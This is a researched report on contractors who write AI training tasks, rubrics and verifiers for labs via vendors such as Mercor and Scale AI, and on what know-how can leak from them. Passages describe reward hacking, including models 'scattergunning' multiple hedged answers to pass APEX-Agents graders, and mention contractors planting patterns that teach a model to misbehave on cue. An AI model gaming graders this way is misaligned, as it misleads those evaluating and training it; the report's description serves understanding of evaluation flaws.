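# Outside experts who write AI training tasks: what they can learn and how far it can be kept secret

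## Who writes training tasks for AI labs, and what counts as insider risk

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a language model in two main phases. In the first, the model learns from an enormous body of text by predicting what comes next. In the second, called post-training, it learns from demonstrations of good work, people's ratings of its answers, and graded practice tasks. Outside experts write much of the post-training material. They include lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers, but also archivists, chefs and private detectives. Most are contractors rather than lab employees, and they usually get the work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages experts and sells their work to AI labs. Well-known vendors include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing.

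Someone who writes training tasks for a model learns something about what kind of work the lab wants the model to do next, which answers the lab accepts as good, and where the current model fails. This is part of the lab's post-training know-how, its knowledge of which tasks, grading rules and quality checks make a model better. Labs would like to keep that knowledge from competitors, but to buy good tasks they have to explain what a good task is to tens of thousands of people outside the company.

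### A task, its rubric and its verifier

Graded practice, or reinforcement learning, runs in a loop. The lab gives the model a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents. The model makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour whatever scored well. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, written by Barber and Denain for the research group Epoch AI, describes this loop and adds that scores have to differ between attempts. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, so a useful task is one that the current model manages only some of the time.

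Suppose the model gets a spreadsheet with a year of sales records and is told to build a pivot table of revenue by region, then write a half-page note to the finance director about the largest change. The spreadsheet program, with its files, tasks and checks, forms a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace in which the model practises. A verifier, a program that automatically checks whether the model did the task correctly, opens the finished file and compares the regional totals with a stored solution. The verifier cannot judge the note, so the expert writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The note earns four points for naming the region with the steepest fall, three for tracing the fall to the one large customer who left, and two for warning that the December records are incomplete. It loses four points if it states a figure that appears nowhere in the file. A person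 or another model then grades the note line by line. The pivot table is one of Barber and Denain's examples; the note and its points are an illustration.

The line about December shows why labs pay experts. A programmer could write the verifier, but only someone who has prepared such notes for a living is likely to think of the missing records. *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's feature in The Verge and New York magazine (published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026), draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do this work. Dzieza explains that a computer can test whether code runs, so a model can learn to write software by trial and error. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing the bar exam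 for lawyers.

### What passes from lab to vendor to contractor

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a cycle in which a lab runs experiments, sees what its model still cannot do, and goes back to the vendor to order new simulated workplaces, better ways of grading attempts, or access to more experts. The vendor's staff can infer from each order where the model is weak and what the lab intends to fix.

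The vendor turns the order into a project with a codename and recruits people for it. At Mercor, according to Fortune (2026), an AI system interviews applicants, and staff then review the interview. Those who are accepted set their own hours, from ten a week to more than forty, on projects that last weeks or months. Everyone on a project receives a project guide, which describes what a good task, rubric or rating looks like. They often also get a model to test their tasks on, because some labs want only problems that the model cannot yet solve.

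Work within a project is divided further. Some contractors write rubrics and others grade those rubrics. Others use the rubrics to judge a chatbot's answers, write ideal answers, or explain step by step how they reached them. Dzieza describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a chat channel where several hundred people were writing sample requests, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Nobody told Katya whose model it was or what the project was for. Managers referred only to "the client", and the project stopped two days later. If contractors work out the client's name, their contracts forbid them to tell even their colleagues.

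Finished work goes back up through reviewers to the vendor and then to the lab, but much less information comes down. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used its environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing model answers. So only the lab can measure whether a batch of tasks improved its model. The vendor has to guess from repeat orders and rejections, and a contractor may see neither.

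A vendor works for several labs, so it has a view that no single lab has. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. It now sells to ordinary businesses too. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that labs and businesses draw on the same experts and evaluation methods, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Foody is writing about labs and businesses there, and does not claim that Mercor carries one lab's methods to another. But people remember what they learned on one client's project when they join the next, and because projects have codenames, a contractor could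 move between rival labs without knowing it.

Labs can also bypass vendors by hiring their own teams to build environments. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" to Barber and Denain, whose list of reasons for it includes saving the vendor's margin and keeping training priorities confidential.

### How many people, and how much money

Vendors' headcounts measure either the people they can call on or the people currently working, and at Mercor the first number is more than a hundred times the second. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports a network of more than five million experts, while Dzieza cites a company figure of about 30,000 professionals working each week. Scale AI's claim of more than 700,000 people with degrees also counts the people it can call on.

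The figure of 30,000 is used for three different measures. Dzieza gives it as the number of people active in a week. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune that the company hired 30,000 contractors in all of 2025, 80% of them in the United States. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Lora Kelley, gives it as the number of contractors Mercor pays every day, at a total of more than $4 million a day. With this much turnover, the three measures are unlikely to produce the same total. The safe reading is that one vendor has tens of thousands of people working in a given week.

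The revenue figures rest on better evidence, since reporters saw financial documents. The Information found that Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies roughly $360 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from makers of AI models. Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors, which *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists among the caveats to the company's headline numbers. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, about two thirds of revenue goes to contractors, and the gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

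On those figures, contractors received about $410 million in six months. As a rough check, the daily payroll of $4 million comes to nearly $1.5 billion a year. Foody put Mercor's annualised revenue for June at just over $2 billion, so the payroll would be a little under three quarters of revenue. The two estimates come from different reporters and are close.

Mercor is not the only company of this size. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training when The Information reported on it, up from $550 million in January. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. Dagher argues for barring these companies from selling to Chinese AI developers, and that argument is stronger if a few firms hold most of the know-how, but the revenue reports also suggest that the market is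 concentrated.

Pay varies widely. The advertisement that brought Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 and above. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered attorneys $400. Mercor's $4 million, divided evenly, would come to about $133 a day for each contractor, so the advertised top rates are a poor guide to what most of them earn.

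### What 18 practitioners told Epoch AI

The fullest public account of how labs buy this work is the one by Barber and Denain. They spoke by call with nine people and had written answers from nine more, spread across companies that build environments, established labs, and "neolabs", the trade's word for newer AI developers. The prices they collected date from around the start of 2026:

| Item | Typical price |
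|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; $20,000 in rare cases |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A vendor's contract with a lab | often six to seven figures per quarter |

Barber and Denain quote an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training. A faulty task can therefore waste more money on computing than the lab saved by buying a cheap one.

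Labs can buy environments and tasks exclusively or share them with other customers. Two founders independently put the exclusive price at four to five times the ordinary one, though two estimates are weak evidence for the exact multiple. Dagher takes the difference as a sign of how much labs gain from data that others lack. Lost sales to other labs also explain part of it, since a vendor would want compensation for them even if the tasks held nothing worth hiding. Still, a lab that chooses an exclusive deal could have had the same tasks for a fraction of the money, so for at least some tasks, keeping them from rivals is worth several times the ordinary price.

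The interviewees' main difficulty was maintaining quality while scaling, which one founder called "the number one bottleneck that people see." The founder added that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. One problem is reward hacking, where a model earns the points without doing the work. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution, or find the repaired code in a later version of the same project. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Tasks also need to be set at the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, as evidence that the task is possible, and one would consider dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70%. Contractors need motivation and supervision too, and may secretly use a chatbot to do the writing.

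Founders who sell managed work benefit from calling management the hard part, but a neolab researcher, on the buying side, made the same complaint, which makes it more credible. Barber and Denain list interviewees from environment companies and labs but identify none as a contractor on a vendor's project, a gap that bears directly on secrecy. Their account therefore comes from the people who write the instructions and check the results. If these people are right that management is the bottleneck, they also have the scarcest know-how, and an ordinary contractor sees it mainly as a set of rules to follow.

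### Insider risk and the three things that can leak

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access leaks, misuses or damages what they can reach. A contractor is an insider in this sense as soon as the vendor opens an account for them, even though they have no job at the lab and may not know which lab it is. The risk takes three forms:

- **Deliberate.** A contractor copies a project guide and passes it to a competitor or a reporter.
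- **Careless.** A contractor lets something out without meaning to. One retail expert told Dzieza of pasting prompts into Copilot and ChatGPT to find out how to make them harder, under pressure from shrinking time limits. Whatever the prompts contained went to two outside services.
- **Compromised account.** An attacker steals a contractor's password and reads everything the contractor may read.

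The distinction affects which protections work. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids passing on confidential information, may deter the person who would copy the guide. It does less to prevent mistakes by someone who is tired and in a hurry, and it does nothing to stop a thief who never signed it. Outsiders can also get in through a vendor's systems without using any contractor's account. The theft of data from Mercor in March 2026 falls near this boundary between insider risk and outside attack.

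Contractors could also do damage by submitting bad material. A saboteur might write rubrics that reward wrong answers, or plant a pattern in the tasks that teaches the model to misbehave on cue. The defence against sabotage is to inspect incoming work. This report is about leaks, but inspection can increase that risk too, because every extra reviewer who checks a task for errors is one more person who has seen it.

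What leaks may be the tasks, the written rules for making them, or the skill of making them.

Tasks are the easiest to copy and to recognise afterwards. A competitor who obtained a thousand of them, with their rubrics and verifiers, could start training at once and would save between $200,000 and $2 million at the prices above. But one contractor seldom has a thousand. Also, once a lab's model passes a task most of the time, the task is of little further use to the lab or to a competitor with an equally good model.

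The written rules consist of the project guide, sample rubrics and the checklist that reviewers use. They take up only a few pages, while the tasks fill a database. A competitor could use the rules to commission new tasks indefinitely and to learn what the lab is trying to improve. But the vendor has to give at least the guide to everyone on the project, which can mean several hundred people, because no one can do the work without it.

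An expert who has spent three months learning to write fair, solvable problems that a strong model fails can take that skill to the next project, whoever the client is, without copying anything. One founder believes that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more in this work than training in machine learning, so the skill can spread well beyond the people a lab would consider researchers. Fewer people know how to run a project with hundreds of contractors and a working system of quality checks, and most of them are on staff at vendors or labs. A contract can forbid these people to disclose a document, but it cannot make them less skilled at their next job. Part of the skill is already public. For example, the pass rates that interviewees gave Barber and Denain appeared in a newsletter anyone can read, so a rival would gain little by hearing them from a contractor. It would gain much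 more by learning which tasks a particular lab has been ordering this month.

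## What one expert sees: a Mercor project with 256 professionals

Vendors do most of this work in secret, but they sometimes publish a set of tasks as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, and explain how they made it. Dagher mentions one such project without naming it, in which Mercor assembled 256 professionals who spent five to ten days building simulated firms to train and test AI agents (models that work through many steps with software tools). *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same project. It gives the same number of experts, an average of 12.9 years' experience and the same former employers, from McKinsey to Disney. Dagher's summary is imprecise about who built the firms. Teams spent five to ten days building them, but the 256 include people who wrote tasks or checked other people's work, so some of them may never have built a firm.

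APEX-Agents consists of 480 tasks set in 33 "worlds", Mercor's word for a simulated firm with its files and applications. The tasks are split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Because Mercor published the method and the tasks, an outsider can trace an expert's work on such a project and estimate how much of the project that expert sees.

### Recruitment and the project guide

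Mercor found the experts for APEX-Agents among the people registered on its marketplace. The best description of what applicants go through is in *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier benchmark. Applicants had a 30- to 45-minute interview, and those who did well took a paid test of one to two hours in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. Mercor gave contracts to those who passed, kept giving them feedback, and dropped people whose work fell short. Applicants therefore learn some of the craft before they join a project, including a few who never join one.

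Recruitment for a client's project follows similar steps. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advertisement for work at $50 to $60 an hour, requires a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a short paid test. It describes the customer only as "a leading AI lab", but it requires applicants to do the tasks on their own Mac, with a recent operating system. The lab may want its model to practise on Apple's software, or the project's own tools may run only on Macs. A rival can learn of the requirement from the advertisement without recruiting anybody.

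A new contributor then needs the project guide. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later Mercor benchmark about bookkeeping, lists four rules of the kind such a guide contains. Each criterion in a rubric must make sense without the others, test a single fact or judgment, require nothing that the prompt did not ask for, and grade the final answer rather than the steps towards it. "Finds the duplicate invoice and corrects the balance" would break the rule about single facts, because a model that found the invoice but did not correct the balance would get no credit for finding it. The rules take half a minute to read, and an expert who has applied them for a week will remember them. A guide written for a client would probably also cover what kinds of task the lab wants and how hard they should be.

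### Building a firm, then trying to defeat a model

Before building began, Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time, and it gave the analysis to contributors so that the tasks would resemble real work. Each team then received a scenario. In one, consultants at the invented NorthPoint Strategy Partners plan a five-year expansion for a company called PureLife Wellness. One expert plays the partner, others play associates or analysts, and someone plays the customer. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) reports that the teams worked in Google Workspace, where they emailed one another and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides as they would on a real job. A finished world holds 166 files on average. There are 33 worlds, and a team member would know their own well and would not need to open the others.

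The accounting benchmark relied more on central planning. For each invented company, Mercor wrote a specification describing every file and task, including the trap each task was meant to catch. A separate register listed every contradiction planted in the files. Anyone with the full specification has the answer key to the whole company. An average of 14 experts worked on each company, but the sources do not establish how many of them had the full specification.

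Once a world was complete, experts wrote tasks for it. One short task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share in the annual accounts. The answer is a single number, but the agent has to find both files and take the right figure from each. For each task, the expert also wrote a rubric of one to ten pass/fail criteria and a gold output, meaning an answer that earns full marks. The expert then graded the gold output against the rubric to check that they agreed.

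Contributors then tried the task on a model, choosing from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and revised it after looking at what the agent produced. Experts learn the most about a model at this step. A banker who has watched an agent take the share price from the wrong spreadsheet knows one thing it does badly and will write the next task with that in mind.

Tasks went through several rounds of review. In the earlier benchmark, reviewers had to approve the prompt before its author could write the rubric, which they then reviewed. They could ask for changes to the prompt or reject it. For APEX-Agents, experts who had not written or reviewed a given task also solved 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, to check that the work was possible and the rubric fair. They found a minor problem in one task in ten, and Mercor applied the corrections to the rest of the set. Outside Mercor, Box helped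 design the file systems, and the legal AI company Harvey gave early feedback on the law worlds.

### The same work for a client nobody names

Work for a paying lab follows a similar sequence, judging by Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*. In its training materials, Mercor tells teams of lawyers, teachers or bankers to role-play a real team in their profession, with their own email, calendar and chat. Each team makes a hundred or more documents about a corporate project, such as a mining company's decision whether to enter the data-centre business. A different team then uses the documents to write "stumpers", as the trade calls requests that make the model fail. The people who make the documents may therefore never see the tasks based on them.

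Katya saw only one stage of this process. Each task took several hours and then went to reviewers. Her first project had several hundred people in one Slack channel. Nobody named the client, but she could see roughly how many people were working and what they were producing.

Katya learned more from her later projects. On the next one she graded conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. She learned this about a company's customers only because the grading required her to read the conversations. The project after that was nearly identical to her first, except that she now also had to make the model fail. She had no way to tell whether the client was the same, but if it was, its model had probably become good enough that ordinary requests taught it little.

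A codename does not hide the client when the material identifies it. A designer whom Dzieza calls Lindsay joined a project for Meta, labelling videos from Instagram Reels, which Meta owns. About 5,000 other people were in the project's Slack. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited the workers to a new one called Nova, which turned out to be the same job at lower pay.

Labels can also reveal the size of a project. Workers told Dzieza of references to a "Management Consulting World No. 133", although APEX-Agents contains only 11 consulting worlds. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the benchmark's September revision, uses a task labelled World221 as an example. Numbers can skip, and some worlds may have failed review, so neither label proves that Mercor built hundreds of worlds. But Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*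 also advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts, over a hundred times as many as the benchmark contained in January.

The published benchmark is still an imperfect guide to client work. The task writers tested their tasks on publicly available models, so any competitor could see the same failures. A client may instead supply an unreleased model. The rubrics may also differ. Those in APEX-Agents average about four criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training, because it rewards partial progress. That would favour longer rubrics like those in the accounting benchmark, which average nearly 14 criteria.

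The greatest difference is what contributors may say afterwards. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* offers the revised benchmark's prompts, rubrics, gold outputs and world files for download, provided nobody trains a model on them. An expert who worked on the benchmark can point to the finished product. But one Mercor agreement that Dzieza quotes allows people on client projects to describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve models for a top AI lab.

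The evidence on the two kinds of project also comes from different kinds of sources. Mercor's papers describe the procedure as its designers intended it and contain little about deadlines or cancelled projects. Dzieza's sources are workers who chose to talk to a reporter, many of them unhappy. Both describe the same sequence of building, writing, testing and review, so that sequence is fairly well supported.

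### What each role sees

The table combines these accounts. The entries for writers and reviewers follow from the work they do. The entries for project leads, who are usually on the vendor's staff, are partly inferred from the documents someone must have to run a project.

| Role | Tasks and files | Written rules | Model failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Their own tasks, and often all the files of one simulated firm | The whole project guide | The model's errors on their own tasks |
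| Reviewer | Tasks by many writers, with rubrics and corrections | The guide and the reviewers' checklist | Errors that recur across writers and topics |
| Project lead | Potentially every task, with counts of accepted and rejected work | The guide, its earlier versions and the client's requests | Totals by type of failure, and how they change from one order to the next |

One person may hold more than one of these roles. Experts on APEX-Agents worked as both contributors and reviewers, which saves the vendor from hiring a second group but lets each expert see more of the project.

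### What model failures reveal

A writer who sees a model fail a task once cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or could succeed on another attempt. GPT-5.2 completed 40% of the APEX-Agents tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11% on all eight, so it had mixed results on 29% of the tasks.

Seeing many failures is far more useful, because they show what kind of practice the model needs. Benchek and colleagues sorted the failures of the three best models on their accounting tasks. Reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures, while failures to gather information or follow instructions together made up only about a quarter. A lab that saw these figures for its own unreleased model would have reason to order more tasks that demand accounting judgment and fewer that mainly require finding the right file. A competitor with the same figures could guess what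 the lab would order next.

Failures can also expose a weakness in the grading. In July 2026 Mercor's researchers noticed that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents by giving several answers to questions that had only one, which Bennett and colleagues call scattergunning. If a criterion required a return of 18%, an agent that reported 18% under one assumption and 22% under another would earn the point, because the grader checked only whether the correct figure was present. To stop this, experts audited the tasks three times to ensure that the files pointed to one clear answer. Mercor also told the models not to hedge and switched to a grading model that gives hedged items zero. The stricter grader wrongly fails 8.0% of correct items, compared with 5.3% for a simpler one.

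Scattergunning is a good example of post-training know-how. Finding it required reading many answers, and fixing it took months, but anyone who worked on the audits could explain the lesson in a sentence. Mercor chose to publish it. If the discovery had been made on a project for a client lab, the lab would have had good reason to keep it secret, but every expert on the audits would still have known it.

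Knowledge of particular failures goes out of date quickly. In January 2026, the best agent completed 24% of the APEX-Agents tasks. A later leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because clearer tasks in the September revision raised results overall. Even so, a list of what models got wrong in January would now be of little use to a rival. The lesson about hedged answers, however, applies to any rubric that checks only whether the right answer is present, whichever model is tested.

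Contractors who never see a breakdown of failures can still learn about a lab's plans by noticing who gets hired. Dzieza gives the example of a vendor that recruits chemists for a lab. After a batch or two, the lab may want only organic chemists, and the others lose their places on the project. They then know which part of chemistry the lab still needs.

### What contractors do not see

Some of the most valuable knowledge stays inside the lab, simply because nobody needs it to write a task:

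- The training algorithm.
- The mix of data: how much law, code or chemistry goes into a training run, and how much of it comes from other vendors or from the lab's own staff.
- Which tasks the lab kept. Contributors to APEX-Agents could look this up when Mercor cut the benchmark from 480 tasks to 240 in September, but people on client projects have no such list to check.
- Whether the tasks helped.

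A contractor can guess at the last of these. Work usually pauses after a batch while the lab finds out how the data affects its model, and the instructions that follow suggest what it found. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had been writing three or four rubrics a week. Late in 2025 the model began to answer even his questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and he was lucky to finish one. Everyone else on the project had the same experience. He could reasonably conclude that the model had improved at linguistics, but he could not know whether the cause was his rubrics, another vendor's data or a larger model.

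A senior employee of a major data company complained to Dzieza that the labs don't tell vendors much either, which is why vendors tell contributors so little. Some of this is unintentional, because labs do not always know in advance what data they need.

### How much a group could piece together

If each contractor sees a small part of a project, several of them could still combine what they know. The figures in this example are invented. A project has 2,000 tasks, and each writer sees 20 of them, or 1%. Assume that each writer's 20 are a random sample. The chance that a given writer has not seen a given task is 0.99, so the chance that none of *m* writers has seen it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *m* times. On average the group covers this share of the project:

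1 − (1 − 0.01)^m

Ten writers together cover about 10% of the tasks, 69 cover about half, and 100 cover about 63%. It takes far fewer reviewers to cover half. If each reviewer sees 300 tasks, or 15% of the total, five of them cover 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%.

The assumption of random samples matters a great deal. If everyone in the group saw the same tasks, adding people would add nothing. If no two people saw the same task, their shares would simply add up:

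| Group | Everyone saw the same tasks | Random samples | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 writers | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 writers | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 reviewers | 15% | 56% | 75% |

For people who write tasks, the last column is often the most realistic, since a task usually has one author. If 100 writers each wrote 20 of the 2,000 tasks, together they wrote all of them, so the formula makes the project look safer than it is. Random sampling better describes people who grade answers from a shared queue, but only roughly. On Katya's second project, managers announced that tasks were coming and everyone rushed to claim them. People who work on the same evening will tend to get similar tasks, so their pooled knowledge will cover less than the formula predicts.

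Real projects also divide tasks by world. The accounting benchmark had 42 experts and ten worlds in its test set, with an average of 14 experts per world. That makes 140 assignments, so the average expert worked on more than three worlds, or about a third of the project. Experts may not have seen every task in their worlds, but 1% would still be far too low an estimate of the share each one saw in a project of that size. APEX-Agents had more people and more worlds, 33 in all. An expert who could open everything in one world would see about 3% of the tasks. Together, 33 such experts could reconstruct the whole benchmark if each came from a different world, or about 64% of it if they came from worlds at random.

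A writer's share of the tasks can also understate how much that writer learns. If the 2,000 tasks fell into ten topics of equal size, a writer given 20 tasks at random would see 88% of the topics on average, despite seeing only 1% of the tasks. Random assignment would give almost everyone a good idea of the lab's priorities. Dividing the work by profession, as Mercor did for its bankers, consultants and lawyers, hides the list of topics much better, because a lawyer who sees only legal tasks cannot tell what the chemists are doing. However, the lawyer learns in more detail what the lab wants from legal work.

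People also see more than they can remember. A writer who spent five hours on a task can probably reconstruct its main idea months later, but is unlikely to have memorised the 166 files that go with it. A reviewer who looked at 300 tasks would remember the common mistakes and few of the details. To hand over usable tasks in bulk, either would have to copy files, which takes more effort than remembering and is easier to detect.

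Members of the group also have to find one another, or someone else has to find them. A large Slack channel makes that easy. On Project Nova, Mercor removed direct messages and all but two channels, which, whatever the reason, made it harder for contractors to compare what they knew in private. But their knowledge can end up in one place even if they never meet. Many sign up with Handshake, Micro1 and other vendors while they wait for work at Mercor, and a competitor that buys from those vendors could end up with dozens of the same contractors.

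Every writer has the whole project guide, so a competitor can get it from one willing person without any pooling. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 people have the guide and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of passing it on. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998^500, or 63%. With 50 people it would be under 10%. A lab that wants more tasks usually needs more writers, so the guide becomes more likely to leak as the project grows, while each writer's share of the tasks gets smaller.

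Dividing the work can therefore protect things that are large and come in separate pieces, mainly the full collection of tasks and simulated firms. It can also hide the lab's priorities across fields, if the vendor assigns each person to one field and keeps them in it. It gives little protection to the rules for writing a good task, or to a discovery like scattergunning, because those are short and many people need them to do the job. Even the tasks are less well protected from reviewers and project leads, who see many of them. Cutting each reviewer's share from 300 tasks to 100 would reduce the portion of the collection that five reviewers could assemble from 56% to 23%. But the vendor would need three times as many reviewers, and each of them would have to read the guide.

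## Scale AI in 2025: open documents and false contributors

Dividing a project limits what each contributor learns only if contributors cannot open files outside their own part and each login belongs to the person the vendor checked. In June 2025, two news investigations reported that Scale AI had met neither condition. Scale is one of the largest vendors and recruits contractors through two platforms it owns, Outlier and Remotasks. Meta bought 49% of the company that same month.

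### Client projects in open Google Docs

Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit. Reporters at Business Insider went through 85 of these documents, thousands of pages in all. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises what they found.

At least seven of the documents were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. They described weaknesses of Bard, Google's chatbot, such as its trouble with complex questions, and explained how contractors should address them. A competitor could have learned from a single manual what the model did badly and how Google had decided to respond. However, Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so manuals that used the old name were probably more than a year old. The list of weaknesses would have been out of date by then, though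 the instructions for fixing them may have stayed useful for longer.

The xAI files covered at least ten projects. One, Project Xylophone, contained about 700 prompts meant to improve a model's conversation on a wide range of topics. A rival who copied the prompts would still have had to pay people to write ideal answers or rubrics to complete the tasks. The Meta material included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech and standards for how expressive it should sound. Those standards may have been worth more than the clips, since no program can check whether a voice sounds suitably warm.

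Scale had also left files about thousands of its contractors open. Spreadsheets listed their personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and others recorded pay disputes and the names of people Scale had banned by mistake. Ticong rightly treats this as a privacy failure, but it also matters for know-how, because a competitor with the spreadsheets could have identified the best of these experienced contractors and written to them.

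No one has shown that a competitor, or anyone else, used the files to do harm. Business Insider's *Dealmaking in the AI age is tricky*, which appeared about five months later, repeated that there was no indication of a breach. That is only mildly reassuring, because people who open a public link without signing in leave no name, so Scale may have been unable to tell a stranger from a contractor. The loss of customers is not a good measure of the damage either, since some large clients paused their contracts because of Meta's stake.

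### Why codenames did not hide the clients

Katya never learned who her first client at Mercor was. At Scale, codenames failed to hide the client because some of the files still had Google's branding on them. Even without it, a manual about a particular chatbot's faults could have revealed the client to anyone who used that chatbot at home, much as the Instagram videos did on Mercor's project for Meta.

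As long as outsiders don't know what Xylophone is, a contractor can mention it in a chat or on a CV and give very little away. Once a single open document connects the name to xAI, every earlier mention of Xylophone can be traced to xAI, even if the vendor later renames the project.

Codenames are still useful because they take almost no effort and keep a casual reader from finding a lab's projects by searching for its name. They work best where the contractor handles only generic material, such as a request for a legal memo, and has no contact with the client's product. Restricting who can open the file protects it much better than a codename does.

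### Why Scale used links, and what it cost to stop

Contractors called the system "incredibly janky", and Ticong suggests that Scale had put speed ahead of security. The spreadsheets also suggest a practical reason. If contractors worked from personal Gmail accounts, Scale would have had to add each address to each document it wanted to restrict, and remove the address when the person left. With an open link, a manager can bring several hundred people onto a project with one message, and they can start reading within seconds. But the link still works after a contributor leaves, and anyone they forward it to can use it.

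Scale replied that it was investigating and had "disabled any user's ability to publicly share documents from Scale-managed systems." This closed the files to outsiders, but it also cut off contractors who depended on the links and delayed their work.

Much of that disruption came from making the change in a hurry. A vendor can keep one list of members for each project and attach it to all the project's documents, so that adding or removing a person takes a single step. Someone has to maintain the list, and contributors will sometimes wait for access, but the work does not stop. The vendor also gets a record of who opened what, which an open link cannot provide. Such a list would have kept strangers out of the Bard manuals, but it would not have stopped a contractor on the project from copying one, or someone else from posing as a listed contractor.

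### Spam on a project for Google

The other investigation, by Inc. magazine, was about the contributors Scale accepted. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, recounts its findings, which came from internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Specialists in Scale's Bulba Experts programme were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled the programme with what the documents called spam: gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning.

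A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved work, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified them. There were no background checks either. "They just hired everybody who could breathe," another former contributor said. The team that assigned contributors to projects once moved 800 spammers into the manager's group, and they spammed every task. Many spammers still got paid, and some whom Scale caught and removed found a way back.

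A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Inc.'s sources are anonymous and some may hold a grudge, but the internal documents support their main claim that spam was a serious problem. Scale may still be right that little of it reached Google.

What Google received makes little difference to secrecy, though, because reviewers inspect a task only after it is written, and by then the writer has had access to the guide, the examples and perhaps the model. A person who plans to submit gibberish may never read the guide, so the 800 spammers should not all be counted as well-informed outsiders. A contributor who joins under false pretences to read the material, and who submits decent work, is more worrying. Spam filters would not catch such a person, and the project was unlikely to keep them out, since it had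 failed to keep out 800 spammers.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect machine-written text, and it called in memos for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A country ban is quick and requires no knowledge of individuals, so it shuts out honest people along with spammers. It also gives both a reason to work under the name of someone who lives elsewhere.

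### The trade in contractor accounts

A vendor usually checks a person once, by looking at an identity document and perhaps holding an interview, and then issues a login. After that, it mostly relies on the login to identify the person. If someone else takes over the account, the vendor's records still describe the original holder.

| Account | Whose identity the vendor has on file | Who reads the project guide |
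|---|---|---|
| Rented | A real person, who takes a share of the pay | A worker the vendor has never met |
| Sold | A real person, who received a single payment | The buyer, or anyone the buyer employs |
| False | An invented person, or the victim of identity theft | Whoever opened the account |

Even a perfect document check at sign-up would find nothing wrong with a rented account, because the document is genuine and its owner has agreed to everything.

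Such accounts are sold openly. Later in 2025, Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reported at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake accounts with AI training companies. Meta, which owns Facebook and a stake in Scale, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters pointed them out. The large training companies forbid resale. Internal documents showed that Scale had been struggling with duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years.

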